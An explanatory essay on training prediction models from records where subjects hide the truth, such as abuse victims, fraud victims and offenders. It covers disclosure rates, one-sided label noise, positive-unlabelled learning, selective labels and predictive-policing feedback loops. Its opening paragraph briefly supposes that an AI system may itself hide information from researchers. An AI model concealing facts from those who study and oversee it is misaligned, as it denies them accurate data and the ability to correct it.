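# Learning from data where the ground truth is hidden by the people it describes

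## Who hides the truth, from whom, and why

Many computer programs that make predictions about people learn from records of past cases, such as hospital charts, police reports and tax audits. Some facts may be missing from these records because the person described knows them and has a reason to hide them. A patient may hide that her partner beats her, a pensioner that he sent his savings to a swindler, a company that its accounts are false. A program that learns from such records learns who told someone or was caught by an investigator, rather than who was abused, defrauded or committing fraud. Research on AI systems now faces the same problem, but there the system itself may be hiding something.

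*Assessment of Musculoskeletal Injuries from Domestic Violence in the Emergency Department* (Giannakopoulos and Reijnders, 2015) describes a 47-year-old woman who came to an emergency department with a painful left forearm and said she had fallen against a wardrobe. X-rays showed that both forearm bones were broken. The doctor also noticed a yellow discoloration around her left eye and on her forehead, probably from an earlier injury, and told her he doubted her account. She then said that her husband beat her frequently and had broken her arm with a baseball bat. When the doctor examined the rest of her body, he found bruises from a wooden spoon and a looped cord.

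The true label, y, is 1 if partner violence caused the injury and 0 if it did not. Her husband caused this injury, so y = 1. The recorded label, s, is the value entered in the dataset. If the doctor had accepted the wardrobe explanation, her chart would have carried s = 0, and any program that later learned from the hospital's charts would have counted her among the women who fall. Her features, x, are the other information a program could use to make its prediction, such as her age, the kind of fracture, and the old bruise. The subject is the person the data describe, in this case the woman.

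Two more quantities belong to the whole group of patients. Prevalence is the share of them for whom the true label is positive, P(y = 1). The disclosure rate is the share of true cases that enter the record, P(s = 1 | y = 1), which reads "the probability that s is 1, given that y is 1". The name is a little loose, since a case can also enter the record because a doctor recognises it or an investigator proves it, with no help from the subject. If nobody enters the record falsely, then

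P(s = 1) = P(y = 1) × P(s = 1 | y = 1).

If a department records violence in 1 of every 100 patients, the true number may be 2, with half of them recorded, or 5, with a fifth recorded.

*DORIS study* (Svensson Malchau, Caragounis and Sundfeldt, 2024) compared women's own reports of violence with their medical charts. Women at an orthopaedic emergency department in Gothenburg, Sweden, filled in a questionnaire in private, and the researchers then looked up the charts of those who reported violence. Sixteen women wrote that domestic violence had caused their injury. Eight of their charts recorded abuse, and the other eight recorded an unspecified fall. The sample is very small, and half is probably too high an estimate of the disclosure rate. The questionnaire was not anonymous and most of the women who received it did not take part, so women who hid the violence from their doctors may well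 have hidden it from the researchers too. *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (Shanmugam, Hou and Pierson, 2024) cites an estimate that only about a quarter of true cases are correctly diagnosed.

### What people stand to lose by telling

Abused people have the best-documented reasons for hiding the truth. *Barriers and facilitators of disclosing domestic violence to the healthcare service* (Heron and Eisma, 2021) reviewed 34 interview and focus-group studies, almost all of them with women. Victims most feared that the authorities would take their children away. They also feared the abuser, who in many cases had threatened them in advance, and they doubted that a clinic could protect them if he found out. Some expected the doctor or their relatives to judge them or not to believe them. Others depended on the abuser for money.

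People's reasons for hiding the truth vary with their position. *Barriers to domestic violence disclosure in healthcare settings* (Barakati, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) extended that review to more men and more countries. Men expected disbelief or ridicule because people around them did not think of men as victims, while women in Sri Lanka and Iran felt obliged to stay silent to protect the family's reputation. A doctor or nurse writes the chart, but the abuser can influence what goes into it by coming to the appointment, as happened in several of the studies.

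Some victims of fraud stay silent even though they want their money back. Parti and Tahir (2023), in *If We Don't Listen to Them*, interviewed 35 people aged 60 or over in Virginia about scams that had hit them or someone they knew. Shame came up constantly, and more heavily when the swindler had posed as a lover. The interviews also turned up a fear that telling one's children could mean losing control of whatever money is left. In one family, after the mother lost money, one son took her checkbook and the other her credit cards, so she could no longer go to the grocery store by herself. For an older victim, that loss of control may matter more than the money already gone.

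Even a crime that the victim reports to the police may not appear in the crime figures. *Blame and Shame in the Context of Financial Fraud* (2022), a joint paper by AARP (an association for older Americans) and the FINRA Foundation (an investor-education foundation), describes officers who assume that a fraud is a civil dispute and do not pursue it. The paper was published to launch a campaign and includes only sixteen interviews with professionals, so it is better evidence that this happens than of how often it does.

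Witnesses and whistleblowers often know something about a person with power over them. VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023), an article by economists who surveyed workers at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer, names retaliation and damage to reputation as the main fears about reporting. It also cites research by Adams-Prassl and colleagues in which people who reported violence by a co-worker went on to lose work and earnings for at least five years. The violence itself may have caused some of that loss, but a colleague who sees it will still conclude that reporting is risky. The employer usually keeps the record of complaints, and a complaint about a supervisor may have to pass through people who work with that supervisor.

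Trafficked people, whom others exploit for sex or labour by force, fraud or coercion, have most of these fears and also fear that the state may treat them as offenders. According to *Identifying Sexual and Labor Exploitation among Sheltered Youth Experiencing Homelessness*, young people in shelters kept quiet because of mistrust, stigma and fear that the police would get involved. Many states treat sexually exploited adolescents as criminals, so disclosure can lead to detention and a criminal record. For people without residence papers, it can lead to deportation. *Physical health symptoms reported by trafficked women receiving post-trafficking support in Moldova* also describes a fear of harm to one's family, which can outlast the exploitation.

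Other people have a lot of control over what a trafficked person's record says. The review *Responding to the health needs of survivors of human trafficking* advises clinics not to let a patient's companion interpret for her. The companion may be working for the trafficker, in which case the doctor hears only what the trafficker allows. Staff also decide what goes in the record, and a health worker in *Healthcare providers' experience of identifying and caring for women* described not knowing what to write down and what to leave out.

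Some offenders hide their own offences to keep what they gain from them. A tax evader keeps the money as long as the tax office does not find out, and a firm that overstates its profits keeps its investors. Offenders rarely disclose the offence themselves. A positive label means that an inspector, auditor or court investigated the case and proved it, so the labels depend on where those people chose to look. Offenders also manipulate the features, for example by using false invoices to make a dishonest firm's books resemble an honest firm's.

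The husband with the bat and the trafficker are also offenders. In these cases, the victim and the offender hide the same fact for opposite reasons. A promise of confidentiality may free the patient to speak, but it gives her husband no reason to tell the truth, and he may respond by keeping her away from the hospital.

### Silence that is not concealment

Concealment here means a deliberate act or silence, by the subject or by someone with power over the subject, that keeps the true label out of the record. True cases also go missing for other reasons, and both kinds look the same in a dataset, with s = 0 where y = 1.

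Some people do not recognise themselves as victims. Heron and Eisma found women who had thought the abuse was a normal part of a relationship. One of Parti and Tahir's informants watched a man wait in a mall parking lot to hand over an "advance payment" on a sweepstakes prize while his wife screamed at him that there was no prize. A man like this will honestly answer no if asked whether anyone has defrauded him.

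Surveys have trouble distinguishing fraud victims who don't realise they were defrauded from those who know and are ashamed. The NASD Investor Education Foundation's *Investor Fraud Study* (2006) tried several wordings of its question on people whose fraud losses the researchers had already verified. The most successful wording drew three times as many admissions as the least successful, but none drew an admission from every victim. The researchers attributed this to victims either not realising what had happened or being too embarrassed to say so, and did not separate the two. The same foundation, renamed the FINRA Foundation, met the same ambiguity in *Financial Fraud and Fraud Susceptibility in the United States* (2013), where far more respondents had lost money in something that was probably a fraud than said they were fraud victims when asked directly.

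Sometimes the truth stays hidden because nobody asks. *Craniofacial fractures sustained under the influence of alcohol* describes what McLeer and colleagues found when an emergency department adopted a fixed procedure for recognising battered women. The share of women whom staff identified as battered rose more than fivefold. Eight years later, the procedure had fallen out of use and the share was back near its old level. Partner violence in the area is unlikely to have risen and fallen by that much, so the share probably changed because of how staff looked for it.

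A wish to hide the truth is often hard to separate from a failure to ask about it. The woman with the broken forearm lied when she arrived, then told the truth a few minutes later, after the doctor voiced his doubt. If he had been too busy to question her, the lie would have stood. It is also impossible to tell from the eight Swedish charts that mention only a fall whether the patients invented one or staff assumed it.

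Ordinary clerical error is the easiest of these to handle. A clerk who types a wrong diagnosis code once in every few hundred charts is as likely to do so for a patient who was beaten as for one who slipped on ice. Because the errors are roughly random and run in both directions, a program that learns from many thousands of charts can largely average them out.

Errors from concealment do not average out, because people with something to lose hide true cases and very few people invent false ones. This is called one-sided label noise. Concealment also depends on the stakes. Suppose mothers stay silent about violence more often than childless women because they fear losing their children. The charts will then show too little violence among mothers, and adding more charts will only make a program more confident in the mistake. Fraud shows a similar pattern. The National Institute of Justice's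 *Examining Financial Fraud Against Older Adults* (2024), based on a large American survey, found that victims who had lost more than the average sum were over three times as likely to go to the police as those who had lost less. Police files therefore overrepresent large frauds. Part of the reason must be that a small loss is not worth the trouble of reporting, so the stakes can affect reporting even without fear.

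Whether people disclose the truth also depends on who asks. Survivors in *Sex trafficking survivors' experiences with the healthcare system during exploitation* said they would rather tell a doctor or nurse about their exploitation than a police officer, because traffickers had taught them to fear the police. The same woman could therefore be a positive case in a hospital's data and a negative one in a police force's.

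The way a survey is framed can also change what people report. Beals (2014), in *The Impact of Survey Context on Self-Reported Rates of Fraud Victimization*, asked 3,000 American adults identical questions about fraud but varied the title, the introduction and the preceding questions. People who believed they were answering a crime survey, and who had just answered questions about robbery and assault, reported less fraud than people who saw a neutral version. The drop was largest among the youngest and oldest adults and those who rated their own social status highly, while Black respondents reported more fraud in the crime version. Beals suspects that mentioning burglary and assault led people to count only the most serious cases as fraud, which would mean they were failing to recognize fraud more than hiding it. Either way, the gap between s and y differs from group to group, which causes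 much the same problem for anyone who uses the answers as labels.

The right remedy depends largely on why someone is silent. Protection from retaliation won't help a man who believes he has won a sweepstakes, but a more specific question might get an accurate answer from him. A frightened witness may already understand the question and need protection to answer it.

### How a program learns from the record

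The programs at issue mostly use supervised learning. A developer supplies a training set of many past cases, each with its features and a label, and the program adjusts itself until it can predict the label from the features. The developer holds back other cases, the test set, to check how well the program does on cases it was not trained on. Two common scores are precision, the share of flagged cases that really are positive, and recall, the share of all positive cases that the program flags. If a program flags 100 patients, 60 of them abused, and the department treated 120 abused patients, its precision is 60% and its recall 50%. Calculating these scores requires knowing who was abused, but the developer normally has only s, in both the training set and the test set.

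Researchers and practitioners have responded to the problem of hidden labels in five main ways, which can be combined. Some estimate how many cases are hidden, using the recorded cases and an assumption about who discloses, and then correct for the missing share. Others propose investigating a random sample of subjects, whatever the record says about them, to find the true labels directly. Others try to make it safe for people to disclose the truth, so that fewer labels go missing. Many developers of tools for child protection and hospitals predict something recorded, such as a foster placement or an expert's rating, as a proxy for abuse. Some critics, chiefly discussing human trafficking, argue that certain hidden facts cannot be predicted from any data now available and that the effort should go into something other than a model.

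## What hidden labels do to a trained model and to its test scores

A program that learns from recorded labels estimates P(s = 1 | x), the probability that a person with features x has a positive entry in the record. The people who use the program usually want P(y = 1 | x), the probability that the fact is true. A positive entry comes either from a true case that somebody recorded or from a false one, so

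P(s = 1 | x) = P(y = 1 | x) × P(s = 1 | y = 1, x) + P(y = 0 | x) × P(s = 1 | y = 0, x).

If nobody enters the record falsely, the last term is zero, which leaves

P(s = 1 | x) = P(y = 1 | x) × P(s = 1 | y = 1, x).

Shanmugam and colleagues start from this identity in their work on partner violence. It applies the earlier formula for a whole population to people who share the same features. The first factor is those people's risk, and the second is their disclosure rate. A program trained on s learns the product of the two.

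The constant-disclosure assumption is that every true case is equally likely to enter the record, whatever its features. If it holds, a model trained on the record gives scores that are all too low by the same factor, but it still ranks people correctly, and a ranking is often all that a hospital or tax office needs. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) point out in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* that real records often break this assumption. For example, a diagnosis reaches a patient's chart only if she sees a doctor, which depends on the severity of her symptoms and her social and economic position.

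### A difference in risk that does not exist

Suppose a hospital treats 5,000 childless women and 5,000 mothers, and 500 women in each group have a violent partner. (The numbers are invented.) Half of the abused childless women tell someone, but only a tenth of the abused mothers do, because they fear losing their children. The charts then show 250 cases among the childless women and 50 among the mothers.

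A program trained on those charts will put a childless woman's risk at 5% and a mother's at 1%. The true figure is 10% for both, so the fivefold difference comes entirely from how often each group discloses. If the hospital has enough social workers to see half of its patients and picks those patients by score, it will see every childless woman and no mothers.

Unequal disclosure can also reverse a real difference. If 1,000 of the mothers and 500 of the childless women had a violent partner, the charts would show 100 and 250 cases respectively, and the program would still rate mothers as the safer group. A milder distortion seems to have occurred in the American emergency-department records that Shanmugam and colleagues studied. Earlier research consistently finds more partner violence among poorer women, but recorded diagnoses showed no consistent trend with income, most likely because doctors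 miss a larger share of the cases among poorer patients.

Collecting more charts does not correct this error. With 5,000 mothers, the program's estimate of 1% has a margin of sampling error of about 0.3 percentage points. With 500,000 mothers, the margin shrinks to about 0.03 points, but the estimate is still a tenth of the true rate.

Adding features to a model can make its predictions of crime worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) explains why with two people who have the same arrest record, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. If the neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person is less likely than the other to offend again but more likely to be arrested again. A model trained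 to predict arrests will therefore use the neighbourhood to rate that person as the higher risk, even though their risk of offending is lower.

Their general result is that leaving out a feature improves predictions of the true label if the feature is uncorrelated with the true label, or if its correlations with the true and recorded labels have opposite signs. Both correlations are measured with the other features held fixed, and the proof assumes that the feature enters the prediction linearly. In the hospital, motherhood is uncorrelated with violence but negatively correlated with recorded violence. A program without that feature would rate every woman at 3%, which is too low but doesn't rank mothers below other women. In practice, it would probably recover some of the difference between the two groups from age or past maternity visits.

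Checking this on real cases requires both labels, and few datasets have them. For 25,918 people arrested for felonies, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had to simulate who really reoffended, so those results only show what would follow from various assumptions. Their medical data are more convincing. Health systems had used predicted spending to choose patients for extra care, and the data also recorded how many chronic illnesses each patient went on to have. A model with 128 features found more of the sickest patients than one with 150, at every size of care programme they tried. The extra features, past spending and demographics, helped to predict spending rather than illness. The released data were synthetic to protect patients' privacy, but they approximate the relationships in the original records.

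### How the test favours the worse detector

Testing the program on held-back cases does not expose these errors, because those cases come from the same charts.

A perfect detector would flag all 1,000 women with a violent partner and nobody else. But only the 300 who disclosed the violence have it recorded in their charts, so the test would count the other 700 as false alarms and give the detector a precision of 30%. A detector that flagged only those 300 women would score 100% on both precision and recall, because its flags would match the charts exactly. Its true recall would be 30%, because it would miss the 700 women the hospital did not already know about.

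The central identity explains the result, because it holds for flagged patients as it does for any other group:

precision on the charts = true precision × disclosure rate among the true cases flagged.

A detector can raise its measured precision by getting better at finding abuse, or by concentrating on women who disclose it. Ordinary training on the recorded label, s, also encourages the second. If the features include a referral to a social worker, or a visit to the one clinic where nurses routinely ask about violence, the model will use them because they predict whether the chart records abuse. The narrow detector, which concentrates on women who disclose, is an extreme case of this.

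Developers often report a third score, AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a program ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table adds two more detectors, one that finds every abused childless woman but no abused mothers, and one that finds every abused mother but no abused childless women. None of the four detectors flags a woman who has not been abused, so the true precision of each is 100%.

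| Women flagged | Precision on the charts | Recall on the charts | True recall | AUC on the charts | True AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 abused women | 30% | 100% | 100% | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Only the 300 who disclosed | 100% | 100% | 30% | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| The 500 abused childless women | 50% | 83% | 50% | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| The 500 abused mothers | 10% | 17% | 50% | 0.56 | 0.75 |

The detectors in the last two rows are equally good, but a hospital that had only the charts would adopt the one for childless women and discard the one for mothers as nearly useless.

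The charts give the perfect detector the right recall and an AUC that is only slightly too low. Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, derive the size of the effect. (Positive-unlabelled learning means training on some confirmed positive cases and a remainder that mixes negatives with hidden positives.) Let α be the share of recorded negatives who are really positive, here 700 of 9,700, or about 7%. To compute AUC on the charts, the developer draws a recorded positive and a recorded negative. With probability 1 − α the negative is genuine, and the program ranks the pair correctly as often as its true AUC implies. With probability α the "negative" is a hidden positive. If hidden and disclosed cases look alike to the program, it can do no better than a coin toss on that pair. So

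AUC on the charts = (1 − α) × true AUC + α/2.

For the perfect detector, this gives about 0.96, the sum of two parts that round to 0.93 and 0.04. The loss is small because hidden cases are a small share of the very large pool of negatives. Precision falls much more because hidden cases make up most of the women the detector flags.

A developer who knows α can invert the formula to recover the true AUC. *Assessing Binary Classifiers Using Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Claesen, De Smet and colleagues, 2015) extends the idea to any score calculated from counts of right and wrong predictions. The developer needs to know essentially only the share of hidden positives, provided the known positives are a random sample of all positives. This condition is the constant-disclosure assumption, and methods that correct the training rather than the test often rely on it too.

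The correction can fail badly without it. Applied to the narrow detector, the formula gives a true AUC of 1.04, which is impossible and would at least alert the developer. A less extreme failure can go unnoticed. For example, a program that uses only whether a patient has children, and scores childless women higher, is worthless for finding violence. Its true AUC is 0.50, but its AUC on the charts is 0.67, and the correction raises this to 0.69, further from the true value.

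This may also explain why studies seem to disagree about whether bad labels make a program look worse or better than it is. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* warns that random label errors raise a program's measured error without necessarily making the program worse, and Jain and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a better-than-chance program always looks worse on incomplete labels than it is. But *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) cites evidence that testing on noisy labels can substantially overstate accuracy. Errors unrelated to the features unavoidably lower a program's measured accuracy. When the features predict the errors, a program can learn to reproduce them, and the test then counts its mistakes as correct. Concealment usually produces predictable errors, because the people with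 the most to lose tend to have something in common.

Researchers who develop methods for such data have the same trouble evaluating their own work. Saunders and Freitas (2022), in *Evaluating the Predictive Performance of Positive-Unlabelled Classifiers*, reviewed 51 articles that proposed new methods and noted that many standard scores cannot be computed precisely without full labels. Many developers therefore start with a fully labelled dataset and hide some of the labels themselves. Jain and colleagues did so with twelve public datasets, choosing at random which positives to keep. This is a fair test of the algebra, but people hide the truth for reasons that random selection doesn't reproduce, so a hospital can learn little from the results about how the method would perform on its own patients.

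### Outcomes that depend on someone else's decision

In the hospital example, the patient decides whether the truth reaches her chart. In many datasets, an official's decision also affects which outcomes are recorded. A judge setting bail has to guess whether a defendant will come back for trial. If the judge keeps him in jail, nobody finds out whether he would have. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). The data show outcomes only for people who received a particular decision, and those people are not a random sample.

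Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) faced this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* when they asked whether a program could make better bail decisions than judges. Such a program would release some people whom the judges jailed. Because those people were not released, there is no outcome to check its decisions against.

Suppose 100 defendants look identical on file. The judge releases 80, and 8 of them miss their trial. If all 20 of the jailed defendants would have appeared, the true rate for the group is 8%. If none would have, it is 28%. The rate is 10% if the jailed defendants resemble the released ones, but the judge may have noticed something in the courtroom that the file leaves out and jailed those most likely to miss trial. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) analyzes this problem formally. When the decision-maker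 has private information, the paper derives only a range for how well a program could do. It reaches a single figure by assuming that the recorded features account for who was released, and that people with any given set of features had some chance of being released and some chance of being jailed.

Lakkaraju and colleagues developed a partial solution to this problem for bail decisions, called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. The analyst starts with the defendants a lenient judge released, whose outcomes are known, and has the program jail the riskiest of them until the total share jailed matches a stricter judge's. The analyst then compares how many of the defendants released by the program and by the stricter judge failed to appear. The comparison requires the judges to have had similar caseloads.

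Contraction works for bail because a court can see whether a released defendant turned up. A doctor who asks a patient about violence may still get a false answer. For hidden facts, the disclosure rate therefore splits into two parts:

P(s = 1 | y = 1, x) = P(someone looks | y = 1, x) × P(the truth comes out | someone looks, y = 1, x).

The 10% figure for mothers might mean that staff asked half of the abused mothers and a fifth of those disclosed the abuse, or that staff asked a tenth and all of them disclosed it. A hospital would need to make it safer to answer in the first case and ask more often in the second.

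Child-protection data involve both steps. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), a study of labels that stand in for the truth, notes that some outcomes, such as foster placement, appear only for families whom hotline staff selected for investigation. A developer who enters a 0 for every other family assumes that nothing was wrong in homes nobody investigated. If the database also records which families were investigated, the developer can leave the other labels blank, but no comparable field marks the patients who lied.

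D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the core problem as having to evaluate a new system with data collected under the system it is meant to improve. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the problem also arises in many decisions outside criminal justice that screen people in or out.

### Investigators sent where cases were already found

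Once a program is in use, its predictions influence who gets checked, and the results become training data for its next version. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a toy example. The program uses a single feature and accepts only people with one value of it, all of whom turn out to be positive cases. Retraining on those people can never correct the program's predictions about everyone else, because the training data doesn't include them.

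*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analysed the loop mathematically for software that decides where police should patrol. In its model, one officer covers two neighbourhoods. An urn holds red balls for one and black balls for the other, and their proportions represent the software's current estimate of where crime happens. Each day someone draws a ball, puts it back and sends the officer to the matching neighbourhood. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. Crimes in the neighbourhood the officer did not visit add no balls.

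If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the proportion of red balls doesn't reveal this. It settles at a random value that depends on the starting balls and on luck in the early days. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final proportion is equally likely. If the rates differ slightly, at 10% and 11%, the officer ends up going to the 11% neighbourhood almost every day, because a small lead brings more visits, and the crimes found on those visits increase the lead.

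Residents report crimes no matter where officers are patrolling, so their reports weaken the feedback loop, but they do not remove it. If two neighbourhoods have crime rates of 10% and 30%, the safer one should get a quarter of the patrols. In the equation that Ensign and colleagues derive, it gets about 18% if reports and crimes found by police carry equal weight, and about 5% if reports carry only a tenth of the weight.

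That calculation assumes that residents report crime in proportion to how much there is. People usually don't report hidden facts that way. In the hospital example, suppose a social worker interviews either mothers or childless women each day and finds violence equally often in both groups, at the true rate of 10%. Women also come forward by themselves, at 5% among the childless and 1% among the mothers. With these figures, the same equation gives 83% of the interviews to childless women in the long run, however much weight the hospital gives to the social worker's own findings, as long as it does not ignore disclosures altogether. Her interviews with mothers are just as productive, but the program does not correct the imbalance because it counts cases found rather than cases found per interview. This happens even if no patient changes what she hides because of the program.

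Ensign and colleagues show that changing which police discoveries are fed back into the software can stop the runaway effect and let the software learn the true crime rates. In the hospital, the same change would make the interview findings usable, but it would not correct the imbalance in the women's own disclosures.

Most of the evidence on real cities comes from simulations. Lum and Isaac ran PredPol, a commercial patrol-planning program, on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, and compared its predictions with an estimate from public-health data of where drug users lived. The program repeatedly sent police to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved well away from the estimated pattern of drug use. Lum (2017), in *Societal Consequences of Biased Data in Predictive Policing*, attributes the problem to incomplete and unrepresentative records.

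Predictions can be biased even when they use only crimes that victims report, which police patrols do not generate. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, tested this with simulated crime in Bogotá. They generated crimes to match each district's rate of victimisation, then deleted some according to how often its residents report. Two different prediction methods both placed too few hotspots in districts where people report less, whatever the actual amount of crime. The simulation had no patrols and therefore no feedback loop, so unequal reporting was enough to cause the error. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) looks for districts whose reporting differs from that of similar districts, but cautions that this difference is not an estimate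 of the missing crime.

Other results are less alarming. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which Brantingham, Mohler and colleagues found no significant racial difference in arrests between days when software chose the patrol areas and days when human analysts did. The trial did not examine the long-term effects of retraining the software on its own results. Analysts may also share the software's bias if they rely on the same records.

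Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and compared PredPol with hot-spot mapping, an older method that sends officers where crimes have clustered. Both produced feedback loops. PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings, and in five it divided police most equally between Black and White neighbourhoods, although its bias grew faster. In some settings the patrols drifted towards White neighbourhoods, the opposite of what earlier studies would suggest. The direction of a loop evidently depends on the city and on the records it starts from. The simulation also assumed that the city's crime records were complete and accurate, and it gave every crime the same 40% chance of being reported, regardless of location. It therefore shows how patrols can affect the data when reporting rates are constant, and it probably understates the problem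 in places where some residents are much less willing than others to call the police.

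## The case for estimating the hidden share and correcting for it

Many researchers in statistics and machine learning treat concealment as a form of label noise, which is any process that makes recorded labels differ from true ones. They argue that an analyst who knows the structure of the noise can correct for it. If exactly a quarter of abused patients told a doctor, 100 recorded cases would mean 400 true ones, and a hospital could calculate that from its existing charts. The low cost is a large part of the appeal. Kumar and Lambert (2023), in *Positive Unlabeled Learning Selected Not At Random (PULSNAR)*, point to the public-health value of estimating how common a condition is without costly in-person assessments or chart reviews.

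### Undoing flipped labels

In the simplest model of label noise, which Angluin and Laird proposed in 1988, every label has the same chance of flipping, and that chance is below one half. If it is 20%, a patient whose true risk is 70% has a recorded risk of 62% (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2), and one whose true risk is 30% has a recorded risk of 38%. The noise pulls both figures towards 50%, but neither crosses it, so a program that answers "yes" above 50% gives the same answers as before. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues explain in *Label Noise* (2024) that a learner can therefore ignore this kind of noise.

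Concealment turns positives into negatives and almost never the reverse. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), cover this case by giving the two kinds of error separate rates. Write ρ₁ for the share of true positives that the record shows as negative, and ρ₀ for the share of true negatives that it shows as positive. A program learns by minimising a loss, ℓ(t, y), which is a penalty for predicting t when the label is y. Natarajan and colleagues replace it with a corrected loss whose average over the noisy labels equals the original loss on the true ones:

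corrected loss for a recorded positive = [(1 − ρ₀) ℓ(t, 1) − ρ₁ ℓ(t, 0)] / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

corrected loss for a recorded negative = [(1 − ρ₁) ℓ(t, 0) − ρ₀ ℓ(t, 1)] / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁).

If nobody enters the record falsely, ρ₀ is zero and 1 − ρ₁ is the disclosure rate, c. A recorded negative then keeps its ordinary loss, ℓ(t, 0), and the loss for a recorded positive becomes

[ℓ(t, 1) − (1 − c) ℓ(t, 0)] / c.

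With c = 25%, each recorded positive counts as four positives and minus three negatives. For example, of four abused women with the same features, one would have the violence on her chart and three would not. The program wrongly treats those three as negatives, and the minus three on the first woman's chart cancels them, leaving four positives.

Natarajan and colleagues' methods were over 88% accurate on one artificial dataset, even with 40% of the labels corrupted. The error margin they prove for the corrected loss widens as c falls, because a few recorded cases then have to represent many hidden ones. The proof also assumes the flip rates are known, but a hospital normally doesn't know how many of its abused patients stay silent.

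In a harder model, the label error rate also depends on the person's features. Patients whose true risk is 60% and who disclose a quarter of the time have a recorded risk of 15%, so their most likely true label is positive but their most likely recorded label is negative. Zhu and colleagues prove that if a share ε of the population may be in this position, no method that uses only the noisy labels can guarantee an error rate closer than ε/2 to the best achievable, however much data it has, unless it makes further assumptions.

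Zhu and colleagues also prove that a program that ignores the noise comes close to this limit, and such a program achieved the best results yet on a benchmark of mislabelled images. Their advice doesn't apply well to concealment. If every group discloses fewer than half of its cases, nobody's recorded risk can exceed 50%, and a program that flags people above that level will flag no one. Correcting for concealment therefore requires a further assumption, and the methods differ mainly in which one they use.

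### One disclosure rate for everyone

The usual choice is constant disclosure. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, proved that under this assumption

P(y = 1 | x) = P(s = 1 | x) / c.

The result follows from the identity for recorded risk when the disclosure rate doesn't depend on x. If 6% of patients with certain features have violence on their charts, and c is 25%, their true risk is 24%. Of 100 such patients, 24 are abused. Six of those are on record, and the other 18 are among the 94 patients whose charts mention no violence. A patient in this group with no violence on their chart therefore still has a 19% chance of being abused. Elkan and Noto retrain the program by entering each such chart twice, as a positive with a weight of 0.19 and as a negative with a weight of 0.81.

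Elkan and Noto estimate c by averaging the program's scores for the recorded positives. A score approximates the recorded risk, which is c times the true risk, so a patient whose features make abuse certain should get a score of exactly c. This method assumes that every recorded positive has such features, which is rarely true in medicine. Suppose the features of recorded victims suggest, on average, a 40% risk. Their average score will be 10% (0.25 × 0.40), so the analyst will take c to be 10%. For the patients with a recorded risk of 6%, the analyst will then estimate a true risk of 60% instead of 24%.

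Elkan and Noto tested their methods on a database of proteins, with 2,453 known positives and 4,906 unlabelled records, among which they had already found 348 hidden positives by hand. Their methods beat the best earlier one. But those proteins were missing because nobody had catalogued them yet, not because someone had concealed them, as a person might conceal something out of fear of a husband.

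*When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* (2026) calls constant disclosure both the most widely used constraint in this field and the most restrictive. In the hospital example, the true risk is 10% for both childless women and mothers, but half of the abused childless women disclosed and a tenth of the abused mothers did, for an average of 30%. Dividing by 30% raises the childless women's recorded risk from 5% to 17% and the mothers' from 1% to 3%. This corrects the total but leaves the fivefold difference between the groups unchanged.

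### Disclosure rates that vary from person to person

If the analyst knows each group's disclosure rate, correcting the counts is easy. *PUe* (2026) explains that a recorded case from a group with disclosure rate e stands for 1/e true cases. In the hospital example, each recorded childless woman counts as 2 and each recorded mother as 10, which gives the true count of 500 for each group.

Estimating those rates from the same charts can fail without any obvious sign. *PUe* warns that an earlier method can assign recorded cases a disclosure rate near 100% and everyone else a rate near zero. Each recorded case then counts as only one case, so the correction does nothing. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025), which studies reports of harm, requires slightly less information. Its method uses only how readily each group makes true and false reports compared with the population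 average, but reports alone don't supply that either.

Weighting cannot correct for a group that never discloses, because the group has no recorded cases to weight. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) follows earlier work in assuming that practically every kind of positive has some chance of being labeled. Its method also requires, for each recorded case, the probability that a person with those features is positive, which is close to what the hospital wanted to learn.

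Researchers can also look for something that changes whether people report the truth without changing the truth itself. *Estimating Program Participation with Partial Validation* (2025), which deals with survey respondents who misreport whether they take part in a programme, suggests the date, length or mode of the interview. If a hospital randomly assigned women to answer questions on a tablet or face to face, any systematic difference in the recorded rates would have to come from disclosure. A companion's presence in the room would not work, because violent partners may be more likely than others to insist on coming.

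Some researchers try to avoid estimating individual disclosure rates. In *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2020) allow the known positives to be wholly unrepresentative of the population of interest. Their method instead requires unlabelled data from both the original population and the new one, and negatives that look the same in both. In *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration*, Teisseyre, Martens and colleagues (2025) argue that existing methods either require individual disclosure rates or make overly restrictive assumptions, and they propose a more general assumption. Both papers advance the theory, but a hospital still has to judge whether the new assumption describes its patients.

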